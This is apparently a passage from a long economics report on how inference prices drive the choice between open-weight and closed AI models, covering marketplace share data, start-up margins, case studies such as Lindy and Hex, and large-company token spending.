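Nagle and Yue treat the forgone saving as the value that buyers place on everything list prices and benchmarks leave out, rather than concluding that buyers are irrational. Even if the saving were half what they estimate, there would still be a lot to explain.

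### What the benchmarks leave out

Nagle and Yue's four benchmarks test general knowledge, science questions, short programming problems and which of two chat answers people prefer. None tests whether a model can change a large existing program, which is much of what professional programmers do. Programming was the largest use of OpenRouter, so an open-weight model could match Claude on all four benchmarks and still be worse at the work many of Claude's customers wanted.

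Failures cost money too, so a small difference in reliability can cancel a large difference in price. If each failure takes a dollar of somebody's time, a model priced at 1 cent per attempt that succeeds 85 per cent of the time costs about 19 cents per success, while one priced at 6 cents per attempt that succeeds 90 per cent of the time costs about 18 cents.

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and scores. Closed models may be better in ways that benchmarks miss, but brand loyalty would produce the same gap.

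### Different models for different jobs

An overall score is also a poor guide to how well a model does a particular job. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in all 12 of OpenRouter's request categories. Google's models led in just over half, while programmers preferred Anthropic's until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived.

Use was much more concentrated within a category than on the platform as a whole. Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Translation had an index of nearly 8,000, about the same as if one model had 89 per cent of use and another had the rest. If buyers thought models with similar scores were interchangeable, they would have little reason to concentrate their use like this.

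Lisk found a particularly sharp divide between open-weight and closed models. When the price of one product line rose by 10 per cent, use of another line in the same group rose by about 1.3 per cent, while use of a line in the other group rose by less than 0.1 per cent. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within the groups than between them, with a 95 per cent range of 10 to 49.

The divide is probably real, since even the low end of that range is large. But Lisk sorted the models into open-weight and closed before estimating anything, so the result can't show that buyers care about openness itself. Open-weight models were generally cheaper, and some developers may have been choosing among models in their price range.

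### Security, legal and brand concerns

Nagle and Yue suggest that companies may pay the premium to have a supplier they can sue, to avoid models developed in China, or because of misunderstandings. In conversations with organisations adopting AI, they met people who believed that using an open-weight model would expose their data to competitors. Others feared that a Chinese model could pass their requests to foreign agents even when it ran on their own computers. These buyers confused the company that trained the model with the company that runs it and receives the data.

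Such concerns probably explain less of the premium on OpenRouter than elsewhere. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups, which rarely have formal procurement rules, yet they still chose closed models for most of their work in 2025. Companies with strict security requirements tend to buy directly from a provider, so they are mostly missing from OpenRouter's figures. Brand could matter to start-ups, but nobody has measured by how much.

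### Switching costs and habit

Many developers moved to new models during 2025. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December existed in February, and together they had about 60 per cent of use by the end of the year. However, Anthropic's customers mostly moved from one Claude model to the next, which takes less adjustment than changing providers. Habit may therefore tie developers to a provider more than to a model. Still, some developers do change providers, and xAI quickly took a large share from Google and Anthropic with Grok Code Fast 1.

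Aubakirova and colleagues found that some groups of early users stay with a model for months, far longer than people who start using it later. They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect and suggest that the model was the first to solve those users' problem. The effort of switching is a weaker explanation because it should keep later users just as long, unless early users had built more of their software around the model.

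Many companies also use one model for everything. Demirer and colleagues found in the Azure records that the share of firms using a single model in a given month fell from over 75 per cent in mid-2023 to just over 50 per cent in mid-2025. Most firms using several models still sent over 90 per cent of their tokens to one of them. Since the models in these records were mostly OpenAI's, even a firm using two models may have had only one provider.

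A company that uses one model for everything may pay more even if it has no bias against cheap models, because that model has to be good enough for its hardest requests. Until the company starts routing easy requests to a cheaper model, the expensive one handles those too.

### Most buyers don't choose the best model either

Even buyers who pay more than they have to usually choose models that score well below the best one. In December 2025, the best model scored over 0.7 on the index that Demirer and colleagues used, but 90 per cent of tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less.

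Developers chose higher-scoring models for some jobs than for others. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51 and those for science 0.47, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Prices varied more, from an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation to $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The legal figure is surprising, because legal mistakes can be expensive. However, OpenRouter sorts requests by job only roughly. Aubakirova and colleagues explain that the software processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and only for a small sample of requests.

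These choices make sense if developers want a model that is good enough for a particular job and see little value in anything better. A mid-range closed model may be good enough when an open-weight model with the same overall score isn't. If so, open-weight models could be used for much more work without ever catching up with the best closed ones.

### Open-weight models take the lead

In late 2025, Aubakirova and colleagues reported that open-weight models accounted for about a third of OpenRouter's tokens and described roughly 30 per cent as the equilibrium. But the bank Citi reported that the share rose from 34 per cent in January 2026 to 65 per cent in June, according to 葉 (2026), in *AI運算成本暴增 企業加速轉用平價模型尋求解方*.

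Counts taken directly from OpenRouter's public data show the same reversal. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which tracks the ten largest developers, shows the open-weight share rising from 40% in March to 60% in mid-June. In *Competition is a discovery procedure*, the investor Tunguz found an even higher open-weight share in early June.

The latest figure for the share is 71.7 per cent, up from 26.8 per cent a year earlier, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026). This is a machine-written summary of an announcement with the same title by Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues (2026), which said that Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open-weight models, would send its users' requests through OpenRouter.

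| Date | Open-weight share of OpenRouter's tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 45% | Demirer and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 25% | Demirer and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 34% | Citi, reported by 葉 |
| Early June 2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| June 2026 | 65% | Citi, reported by 葉 |
| November 2026 | 72% | Hugging Face, summarised by SnipVote |

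The sources count slightly different sets of models, so small differences between rows mean little. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measures of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

The share of tokens processed by open-weight models rose similarly on a second marketplace, the AI Gateway run by the web-hosting company Vercel. It was 29 per cent in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), and 56 per cent in August, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). The rise was therefore not limited to OpenRouter, although Vercel's customers are also mainly developers.

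Most spending probably still goes to closed models. On Vercel in June, open-weight models accounted for 29 per cent of tokens but just under 4 per cent of spending, so a closed-model token cost about ten times as much on average. SnipVote reports a roughly fourfold difference on OpenRouter in November. At that ratio, with 72 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, open-weight models would account for only about 39 per cent of spending.

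### Price, better models or new users?

The rise in 2026 did not come from a wider price gap, since the gap narrowed. Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open-weight ones in Nagle and Yue's 2025 data, but about four times as much in November 2026. The gap was smaller still at the top of the range, where the best open-weight model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed one in September, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Some closed models have become cheaper than the average open-weight model. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with SnipVote's open-weight average of $0.28.

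Some closed models, notably GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, became more expensive to use in the spring of 2026, while the open-weight share was climbing. But Lisk estimates that a 50 per cent rise in the price of one closed product line would increase use of an open-weight line by less than 0.5 per cent. The open-weight share on Vercel also nearly doubled between June and August, even though OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra at the end of July.

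However, the same price gap matters more when the bill is larger, because the cost of switching stays about the same. If a company's spending grows 13-fold, as Ramp found for the average business in the year to January 2026, a switch that would have taken 25 months to pay for itself takes less than two.

In June the bank UBS found that about 60 per cent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, with routing as a central technique, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. Vercel says its customers route high-volume work to cheap models and keep high-risk work on the best ones.

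Open-weight models also became good enough for more of that work. Dataconomy reports that in early 2026 the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering test, compared with 80.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. This test is much closer to what programmers pay for than the benchmarks in Nagle and Yue's study. Tunguz found that use of open-weight models jumped after new releases and then settled at a higher level, which also suggests quality mattered.

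Yet open-weight models have not clearly caught up. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on GPQA in the first half of 2025, while Mozilla estimates a lag of about 19 weeks (4.4 months) on the length of tasks that models can complete. The tests differ, but there is no sign in these results that the lag is shrinking. Even if the lag stays constant, open-weight models can take over more work each year, because most jobs don't get harder as models improve. Mozilla concludes that either kind of model can now do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

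Most of the open-weight tokens come from work that was not on OpenRouter at the start of the year. Lisk counted 9.9 trillion tokens in the last week of the sample, in February 2026. By late November the weekly total was 210 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). If Citi's January share still held in February, weekly use of open-weight models grew from about 3 trillion tokens to 150 trillion, while use of closed models grew about ninefold, from 6.5 trillion to about 60 trillion, despite a large loss of market share.

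So the rise came mostly from new work, and much less from existing work that developers moved from closed models. The new work probably came both from new customers and from old ones running more agents, though the totals don't separate the two. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60 per cent as Chinese open-weight models spread. OpenRouter charges a percentage of what customers spend, so the average price they paid per token must have fallen sharply too, unlike in 2025.

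Some of the new use was free or came from very few buyers. Dataconomy reports that giveaways by developer tools, including Cline, inflated the use of MiniMax M2.5. In early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 77.8 trillion tokens in a week, more than half of the total for the top ten models. Its use had fallen 28 per cent from the week before. That drop of about 30 trillion tokens was larger than the combined total of 17 trillion for the two models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the top ten. Thousands of small developers are unlikely to all cut their use in the same week, so a few very large customers probably account for much of DeepSeek's use. If so, counting customers instead of tokens would make the open-weight share considerably lower.

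## How does inference price shape a start-up's choice of model?

A company's accounts can often show why it chose a cheap model, which marketplace totals can't. When a start-up sells an AI product, inference is a direct cost of every sale, and the bill grows as customers use the product more, whether or not they pay more.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which include inference. A start-up uses it to pay salaries and all other expenses, and investors' money covers any shortfall. The price of a token therefore affects how much the start-up earns from each customer and how soon it runs out of money.

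### From token price to survival time

Suppose a start-up charges subscribers $20 a month. An ordinary subscriber uses 10 million tokens a month, and a heavy subscriber uses 40 million. If inference is the only direct cost, the start-up's monthly gross profit on each is as follows.

| Subscriber | At $1 per million tokens | At $0.20 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (10 million tokens) | $10 (50% margin) | $18 (90% margin) |
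| Heavy (40 million tokens) | −$20 | $12 (60% margin) |

The start-up charges a flat subscription, so a heavy user pays the same as an ordinary one but costs four times as much to serve. At $1 per million tokens, the loss on one heavy user cancels the profit from two ordinary ones, so if more than a third of subscribers are heavy users, the company loses more money as it grows.

Suppose this start-up has 10,000 subscribers, a quarter of them heavy users, $3 million in the bank, and $200,000 a month in salaries and other fixed costs. If inference costs $1 per million tokens, the start-up makes a gross profit of $25,000 a month, loses $175,000 a month after fixed costs, and runs out of money in 17 months. At $0.20 per million tokens, it loses $35,000 a month and can last about seven years.

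### Passing the bill to customers

The start-up could charge by use instead. At $2 per million tokens, the ordinary subscriber would still pay $20 and the heavy user would pay $80, with a 50 per cent margin on both. The heavy user might leave, but the company would no longer lose money on them if they stayed.

Newcomer reports that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, lost the most money on individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily, while business contracts that combined a per-user fee with a usage charge had much better margins. According to devtake, Cursor's business sales had a positive gross margin by spring 2026, but its individual plans still lost money.

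Customers notice when start-ups pass inference costs on to them. An employee of the travel company Priceline said that a routine Cursor renewal was four to five times more expensive, according to TechCrunch's *The token bill comes due*. Some of that increase may reflect heavier use.

The shift to usage-based pricing is gradual. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), a survey of more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products, found that the share of companies charging by consumption rose from 35 to 42 per cent in six months, though subscriptions were still the most common arrangement. Usage-based pricing gives customers a reason to care which model a product runs on, because the model's price now affects their bill.

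### What start-ups earn after paying for inference

In the same survey, gross margins on AI products were 45 per cent in 2025 and were projected to rise to 53 per cent in 2026 and 59 per cent in 2027. According to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data*, the 2024 figure was 41 per cent in an earlier round, in December 2025, which covered mostly American companies with less than $100 million in revenue.

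ICONIQ is an investment firm with stakes in some of the companies in its report, and its figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. Companies that had already closed could not take part, so the average for all companies that tried to sell an AI product was probably lower.

Margins also vary widely around the average. 3L3C's *AI compute margins* cites 2025 figures from Bessemer, another investor, that put gross margins at about 25 per cent for the fastest-growing AI companies and 60 per cent for steadier ones. Some companies had negative margins. Investors in conventional software expect 75 to 80 per cent.

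Even these numbers may overstate the companies' gross margins. The Information reports that some start-ups record part of their inference spending as marketing. Suppose a company earns $100 and spends $80 on inference. If it counts $30 of that spending as marketing, its reported gross margin rises from 20 to 50 per cent, although it has no more money than before.

The share of a start-up's revenue that goes on inference is less clear. SaaStr's *Inference Costs Average 23% of Revenue at AI B2B Companies* treats ICONIQ's figure as a share of revenue, but 3L3C's *AI Inference Costs* describes it as a share of an AI product's total cost. The second reading is more plausible because 3L3C lists the figure next to a 26 per cent share for staff. On that reading, a company that spends more on its product than it earns would spend more than 23 per cent of its revenue on inference.

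Regulators have begun to ask listed companies about their AI costs, but almost none have given a figure, according to CloudZero, which sells cost-management software.

### How many customers a cheaper model can afford to lose

A start-up can profit from switching to a cheap model even if the product gets worse and some customers leave. In the example, an ordinary subscriber brings in $10 a month with the expensive model and $18 with the cheap one. The switch pays unless the start-up loses more than 44 per cent of its subscribers, since 56 subscribers at $18 bring in about as much as 100 at $10.

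The answer changes a lot if the same 10 million tokens go into a more expensive product.

| Monthly subscription | Gross profit with the expensive model | Gross profit with the cheap model | Subscribers the start-up can lose before the switch stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $10 | $18 | 44% |
| $50 | $40 | $48 | 17% |
| $200 | $190 | $198 | 4% |

The price of inference should therefore matter most to start-ups that sell cheap subscriptions to people who use a lot of tokens. If inference is a small part of what the customer pays, even a slightly better model can be worth several times the price. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of switching to a cheaper model, because it leaves out the cost of replacing lost customers and investors may care more about growth than profit.

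### Lindy's move to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up, sells an AI assistant for email and calendars. Its founder, Flo Crivello, said in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that Lindy was paying Anthropic more than it paid its staff of over two dozen. In June 2026 he announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which was about ten times cheaper. He called the switch "a matter of survival for the business", according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*.

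Škvorc, an engineer at Lindy, writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that the company moved most of its traffic to DeepSeek and cut inference costs on that traffic by about 90 per cent. Lindy still uses Claude Sonnet when a user selects it or a task needs a stronger model.

The move took much more work than changing the model's name. Lindy first tried Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which did well when the company replayed past tasks but disappointed real users almost at once. One user said it felt as if the assistant had had brain surgery overnight. Lindy then tested several other models and found that the same model could score differently depending on the host. After choosing DeepSeek V4 Flash, it rewrote its prompts until the results roughly matched the old ones, then moved users over in stages.

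Lindy also checked whether people kept using the product, which takes weeks to measure. Customers may use a slightly worse assistant less without complaining about it. Škvorc says retention held up, but he gives no figures, and his article is also a recruitment advertisement.

Lindy had set its own prices on the assumption that models would keep getting cheaper. That is reasonable if an existing level of performance is good enough. If prices fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye estimated, the ordinary subscriber who costs $10 a month to serve would cost less than $1 a month after a year. A start-up whose customers always expect the newest model benefits much less from falling prices.

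Crivello has said Lindy could return if Anthropic cut its prices sharply. Anthropic now sells Claude Haiku 5.5 for $0.50 per million output tokens, less than the lowest output price DeepSeek listed in September, so the price comparison may already have changed.

### How common are such moves?

Other start-ups have reported similar moves. *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek without breaking everything*, another company's account, reports that annual costs for the first three types of agent the company moved fell by 62 per cent, from about $606,000 to $231,000. Detail, which makes bug-finding software, moved 90 per cent of its work from Claude and Gemini to a custom model and Zhipu's GLM, according to Digital Today.

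Crivello told NPR that every AI founder he knows has switched to Chinese models or is thinking about it. Spending records suggest a much smaller shift among businesses in general. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that, among Ramp customers that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that host open-weight models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July.

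Both could be true, because most of Ramp's customers probably buy AI for their staff rather than build products with it, so they have less reason to deal with a host directly. The count also misses companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. It is still a useful check on founders' stories, since a company that saves millions by switching is more likely to talk about it than one that tried and gave up.

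### Hex leaves the choice to its customers

Hex, which sells an AI tool for data analysis, added Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 in July 2026 but kept its expensive models. In Hex's own tests, Claude Opus 4.7 cost 2.22 times as much per task as Kimi but took 65 per cent as long. Kimi did better on questions that needed difficult analysis, while Opus did better by eight percentage points when the model had to explore a customer's database without a prepared guide. Kimi saved little money on charts, and a few of its runs used far more tokens than usual.

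Hex's customers pay for this use in credits, so they get the saving when they choose Kimi. Chief executive Barry McCardel, quoted by 凤凰网, says about half of them had used it within two weeks. That is a fast response, but the figure includes customers who may have tried Kimi only once, and Hex doesn't say what share of its work moved to the model.

The same product update brought back Claude Fable 5 for customers who agreed to data retention and let administrators choose a default model for everyone at their company (Hex, 2026). One manager at a company that uses Hex may therefore decide how much the price matters.

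When Hex announced Kimi, it claimed that open models had caught up with closed ones. By October, Hex was comparing newer models on a newer benchmark. According to its *Research Blog*, no other developer had matched the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on that benchmark until Meta did with Muse Wonder. Kimi had matched Opus 4.7, but customers who wanted the best analysis still had reason to pay more.

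### Start-ups that kept paying

Comment.io, a new start-up building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, decided against cheaper models. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, told NPR that saving a few dollars wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing a model's mistakes.

Gordner's choice differs from Lindy's because he was describing the models that Comment.io uses to write its software. Their cost depends on how much code the company writes and doesn't grow with each new customer. A better model can also save a small team a lot of expensive time. Even so, his choice depends partly on a low effective price, because he pays through monthly subscriptions that he says OpenAI and Anthropic sell at a huge discount. He expects to look at Chinese models once the discounts end.

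ICONIQ's survey is stronger evidence that many companies will pay for quality. Between its two most recent rounds, the share of companies using Anthropic's models rose from 51 to 81 per cent, even though Anthropic was one of the more expensive providers. Two thirds of companies also said they were earning more, or losing less, on each query. They credited better routing, better control of inference costs and growing revenue. Companies can evidently improve their margins without giving up expensive models.

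However, the companies used an average of 3.3 models each, and a company counts as an Anthropic user even if it sends Claude only one request in a hundred. SaaStr's *The Builder's Economy* puts open-source models at 40 per cent among companies that build applications. The two findings are consistent if many start-ups, like Harvey, use both Anthropic's models and open-source ones.

### Free tokens

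A start-up that doesn't pay for its tokens has no immediate reason to choose a cheap model. Pylon, which makes customer-support software, has received about $1.6 million in free tokens from one vendor in 2026, plus $65,000 from a second and $10,000 from a third, according to The Next Web's *A million words costs $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek*. The article is from late July, so the largest gift averaged more than $200,000 a month.

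Pylon's chief executive, Marty Kausas, said he saw "zero loyalty" among buyers. But over 95 per cent of Pylon's free tokens came from one vendor, which gave the company a strong reason to use that vendor's models while the offer lasted.

Young companies can get large credits before they have much revenue. Hans Ibarra, founder of the voice start-up Dialogus, received competing offers, some totalling more than $3 million in tokens and cloud computing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*. A typical American start-up raises about that much in its first large investment round. OpenAI and Anthropic have each offered $500,000 in credits to every company in the start-up programme Y Combinator, without asking for shares.

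In the earlier example, the start-up with 10,000 subscribers would spend $175,000 a month on the expensive model. If it received $500,000 in credits from each of two providers that charged the same price, the credits would cover its inference bill for almost six months. Its revenue would then exactly cover its fixed costs, so it would stop losing money. The cheap model would cost $35,000 a month if the credits didn't cover it, so the expensive model would be cheaper for the start-up until the credits ran out.

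Credits therefore let a start-up put off choosing a model by price, and they can make the eventual switch harder if it builds its product around a model it can't afford without them. They also weaken the survival channel while they last. Some founders say credits have let them put off raising money, according to OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power*.

A discounted subscription can also hide the price of inference. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, ran 1,000 agents on a top Anthropic model through a subscription that cost $200 per employee. When Anthropic stopped allowing this use, the same kind of work would have cost about $100,000 a day at pay-per-use prices, Telnyx's chief executive told the *Wall Street Journal*. Telnyx moved most of the work to Zhipu's models and kept Claude Fable for planning.

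### Investors who pay for growth

Venture capital can cover a start-up's inference bill for longer than credits can, but mainly if the company is growing very fast. SaaStr advises founders that investors will fund heavy inference losses only for companies in roughly the top tenth by growth, and that for everyone else venture money is "just deferred pain".

Cursor was one of the exceptions. Its gross margin was minus 23 per cent in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information, so it spent $1.23 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. Yet its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in November to $2.7 billion the following spring. According to devtake, investors discussed investing more than $2 billion during that time at a valuation above $50 billion, up from $29.3 billion six months earlier.

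For a company in that position, a cheaper model that slowed growth could have been a bad choice even if it made every customer profitable. In Bessemer's figures, the fastest-growing companies also had low margins. Investors may have funded these losses because the companies were growing quickly, or the companies may have grown quickly because they sold inference for less than it cost.

### When inference costs push a company to sell

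The clearest cases of inference costs threatening a company's independence are among makers of AI coding tools, which were sold rather than closed. Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, was discussing a new investment at a valuation of $2.85 billion in February 2025. By April it planned to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion instead. In discussing why such a fast-growing company would sell, TechCrunch's *The high costs and thin margins threatening AI coding startups* (2025) cites insiders who say that coding assistants can lose huge amounts of money.

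The OpenAI deal collapsed, and the AI coding company Cognition bought Windsurf in July. Sacra, which researches private companies, describes Windsurf's gross margins as "materially negative" and gives the price of leading models as the main cause. Windsurf's revenue from large customers had been doubling every quarter, so poor sales don't explain the decision to sell. Besides the margins, the founders may have worried about competition or liked OpenAI's offer.

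Cursor's sale is weaker evidence of financial distress. In April 2026, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, which it later exercised. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* says Cursor had a gross margin of about minus 20 per cent, and that the deal gave it an owner that could finance its growth and computing power to train its own models. But investors had been ready to finance Cursor without the deal. Ding, in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption*, adds that Cursor had a slightly positive gross margin for at least its first year, so its product did not have to lose money. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) interprets the deal mainly as a bet that computing power limits how good a coding product can be.

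A start-up with a negative margin can still be worth more to a buyer that owns models. Suppose the start-up earns $100 and pays a provider $120 for inference. If the buyer can supply equally good output for $60, the same customers bring in a gross profit of $40. High prices for closed models can therefore push start-ups to sell themselves to companies that don't have to pay those prices.

After a sale like this, customers keep using the start-up's product, so its tokens stay in the market, whereas a closure would remove them. The new owner may move the customers' requests to its own models. The effect on market shares then appears in the switching channel, even though pressure on the start-up's survival helped cause it.

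Closures caused by inference bills may also be rare because founders can anticipate the problem. Alchian argues that the market can select firms that never think about their costs, but Crivello repeatedly discussed Lindy's Anthropic bill with his finance chief. Lindy switched models while it still had time to test a replacement.

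## How does inference price shape a large company's choice of model?

Large companies use AI models in two ways, and price matters differently in each. A model inside a product adds to costs with every customer request, as it does at a start-up. Spending on a model that helps the company's own staff, mainly its programmers, competes with spending on their salaries.

Pinterest runs the assistant in its app on open-weight models that it has trained further on its own data. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Pinterest's chief executive, William Ready, told investors each transaction costs less than 8 per cent of what it would with a comparable closed model. If such an assistant answered 100 million requests a month and a closed model cost one cent per request, the switch would cut the monthly bill from $1 million to less than $80,000. Ready's figure probably leaves out the cost of the extra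 training. He also said the open models did the job better, though he had reason to present the choice favourably on an earnings call.

### Tokens and salaries

Suppose a company has 5,000 engineers who cost it $250,000 a year each, or $1.25 billion in total. It spends $1,000 a month per engineer on tokens, or $60 million a year. Moving everyone to models that cost half as much would save $30 million. If the engineers' output is worth what the company pays them, a 2.4 per cent fall in output, equivalent to just under one hour of a 40-hour week, would cancel the saving.

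Managers can see the token bill to the cent, but hardly any company can measure a 2.4 per cent change in its engineers' output. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much managers believe the better model is worth.

The effect of price also depends on how much the company already spends. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, gave the Associated Press an illustrative figure of $200 per developer per month (O'Brien (2026), *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*). *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the heaviest-spending businesses in Ramp's data spend about $7,500 per employee per month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $50,000 a month assuming 250 working days a year. The table compares each figure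 with the $250,000 engineer.

| Whose spending | Tokens per person per month | Tokens as a share of pay | Saving from halving the bill, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain's illustration | $200 | 1% | 0.5% |
| The example company | $1,000 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Heaviest spenders in Ramp's data | $7,500 | 36% | 18% |
| OpenAI's median researcher | $50,000 | 240% | 120% |

OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers almost certainly cost more than $250,000 a year, so the last row exaggerates the burden. Even so, at close to that level of use, a company that cares mostly about quality still has to consider price. The research firm Gartner projects that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, according to IT Pro.

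Heavy use may still be worth the money. In June, TechCrunch reported data from Jellyfish, which tracks software teams' work, showing that the heaviest users of AI were twice as productive as other developers but used ten times the resources. If an ordinary engineer in the example uses $1,000 of tokens a month, a heavy user would cost an extra $108,000 a year and produce extra output worth $250,000.

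This calculation is only as reliable as its measure of output. The best engineers may use more AI, in which case the tokens didn't cause the whole difference. More code also doesn't necessarily make a better product. *Uber's tech chief says the AI 'tokenmaxxing' era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said earlier in the year that the link between higher AI spending and successful features was not there yet. If the extra code has no value, a company can reduce its token spending without losing anything.

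### What else enters the choice

A large company usually has to approve a supplier before its engineers can use a cheap model. Security staff want to know where the data goes, who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it. According to AI Engineer (2026), Uber sends requests through its own gateway, which is meant to keep personal data from reaching outside vendors by default and to link each request to a user and project. 葉 reports that security concerns long kept Chinese models out of large companies, even while many start-ups used them.

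Existing cloud contracts can partly remove this obstacle. Amazon's cloud now offers models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers, and Microsoft's offers DeepSeek, according to 赵's *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出，企业转向低成本模型与开源中国模型*, a Chinese account of research by the bank UBS. A company with such a contract can try a cheap model without signing up a new supplier or sending data to China.

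BCG estimates that each additional cloud adds about 30 per cent to operational overhead, because staff have to manage another set of accounts, networks and security rules. If a company spends $2 million a year on that work, a second cloud would have to save it more than $600,000 a year to be worthwhile.

Reliability can matter more than either. The 5,000 engineers cost about $625,000 per working hour, so a cheaper service that left them idle for 48 more hours a year would cancel the $30 million saving. The real loss would be smaller because engineers can do other work during an outage, but the risk of such losses explains why large buyers want contracts that guarantee a level of service.

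In *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026) argues that large companies pay premiums for reliability, administrative tools and audit trails. Rolfes estimates that a typical agent task costs $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $5.83 with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, even though an attempt with Muse Spark costs only about a fifth as much. The estimate adds $17 for each failure and assumes that Opus succeeds 90 per cent of the time and Muse Spark 75 per cent. The result depends on those assumed rates, and Muse Spark would be cheaper if it succeeded 88 per cent of the time.

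The person who chooses the model often doesn't pay for it. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, found that 27 per cent of spending on AI applications started with individual users, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary software. An engineer who picks a cheaper, weaker model loses time fixing its mistakes, while the employer keeps the money saved. The engineer therefore has good reason to pick the best model available unless the employer steps in.

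### What large companies say they want

Menlo has asked companies why they change models. In 2024, 46 per cent cited security and safety, 44 per cent price and 42 per cent performance, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2024). In mid-2025, 61 per cent cited performance, 36 per cent price and 22 per cent security, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. The 2025 survey had only 150 respondents, so the fall in the share citing price could be due to chance, but the rise in the share citing performance is probably too large to be.

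The companies' behaviour is more informative than their reasons. Only 11 per cent had changed provider in the previous year, while about two thirds had moved to newer models and 23 per cent had kept the same model. So in 2025 a cheaper rival had little chance of displacing a large provider altogether.

Surveys disagree about which provider leads, and each investor's survey puts a company it has invested in first.

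| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Sponsor has invested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, mid-2025 | 150 technical decision-makers, some at start-ups | Use | 32% | 25% | 20% | Anthropic |
| Menlo, December 2025 | About 500 US decision-makers | Spending through APIs | 40% | 27% | 21% | Anthropic |
| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Expected spending in 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | OpenAI |

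The mid-2025 shares come from Menlo Ventures (2025), and the sample details come from TechBriefly (2025). The January survey is by Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) and appears in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. The Decoder reports the expected shares.

Both investors could be roughly right if OpenAI has more large companies as customers while Anthropic earns more from software development. Menlo weighted its answers by the size of each application and included start-ups, so coding products that use huge numbers of tokens count heavily. Wang and colleagues excluded start-ups and surveyed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They found OpenAI's models in production at 78 per cent of these companies and Anthropic's at 44 per cent. Separate data on about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies showed a similar gap.

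The January survey also suggests that price was a minor concern. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers used one of its two newest and more expensive models. Many OpenAI customers still used older models, mainly because these worked well enough. Respondents said the full cost of running open-weight models was getting closer to that of closed ones. Where closed models still cost more, respondents said their better performance justified paying the difference.

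The companies spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models. That is 0.7 per cent of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, and most of the companies were larger. Wang and colleagues warn that their respondents were not a random sample and may have been unusually advanced in using AI. The respondents also answered before the big bills of 2026 arrived.

### From leaderboards to limits

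In early 2026 many technology companies treated heavy token use as a sign of good work, a practice called tokenmaxxing. Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews, according to Landymore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens, though Nvidia benefits from this spending because it sells the chips that produce tokens. An employee who wants to rank higher on token use has no reason to save tokens or look for a cheaper model.

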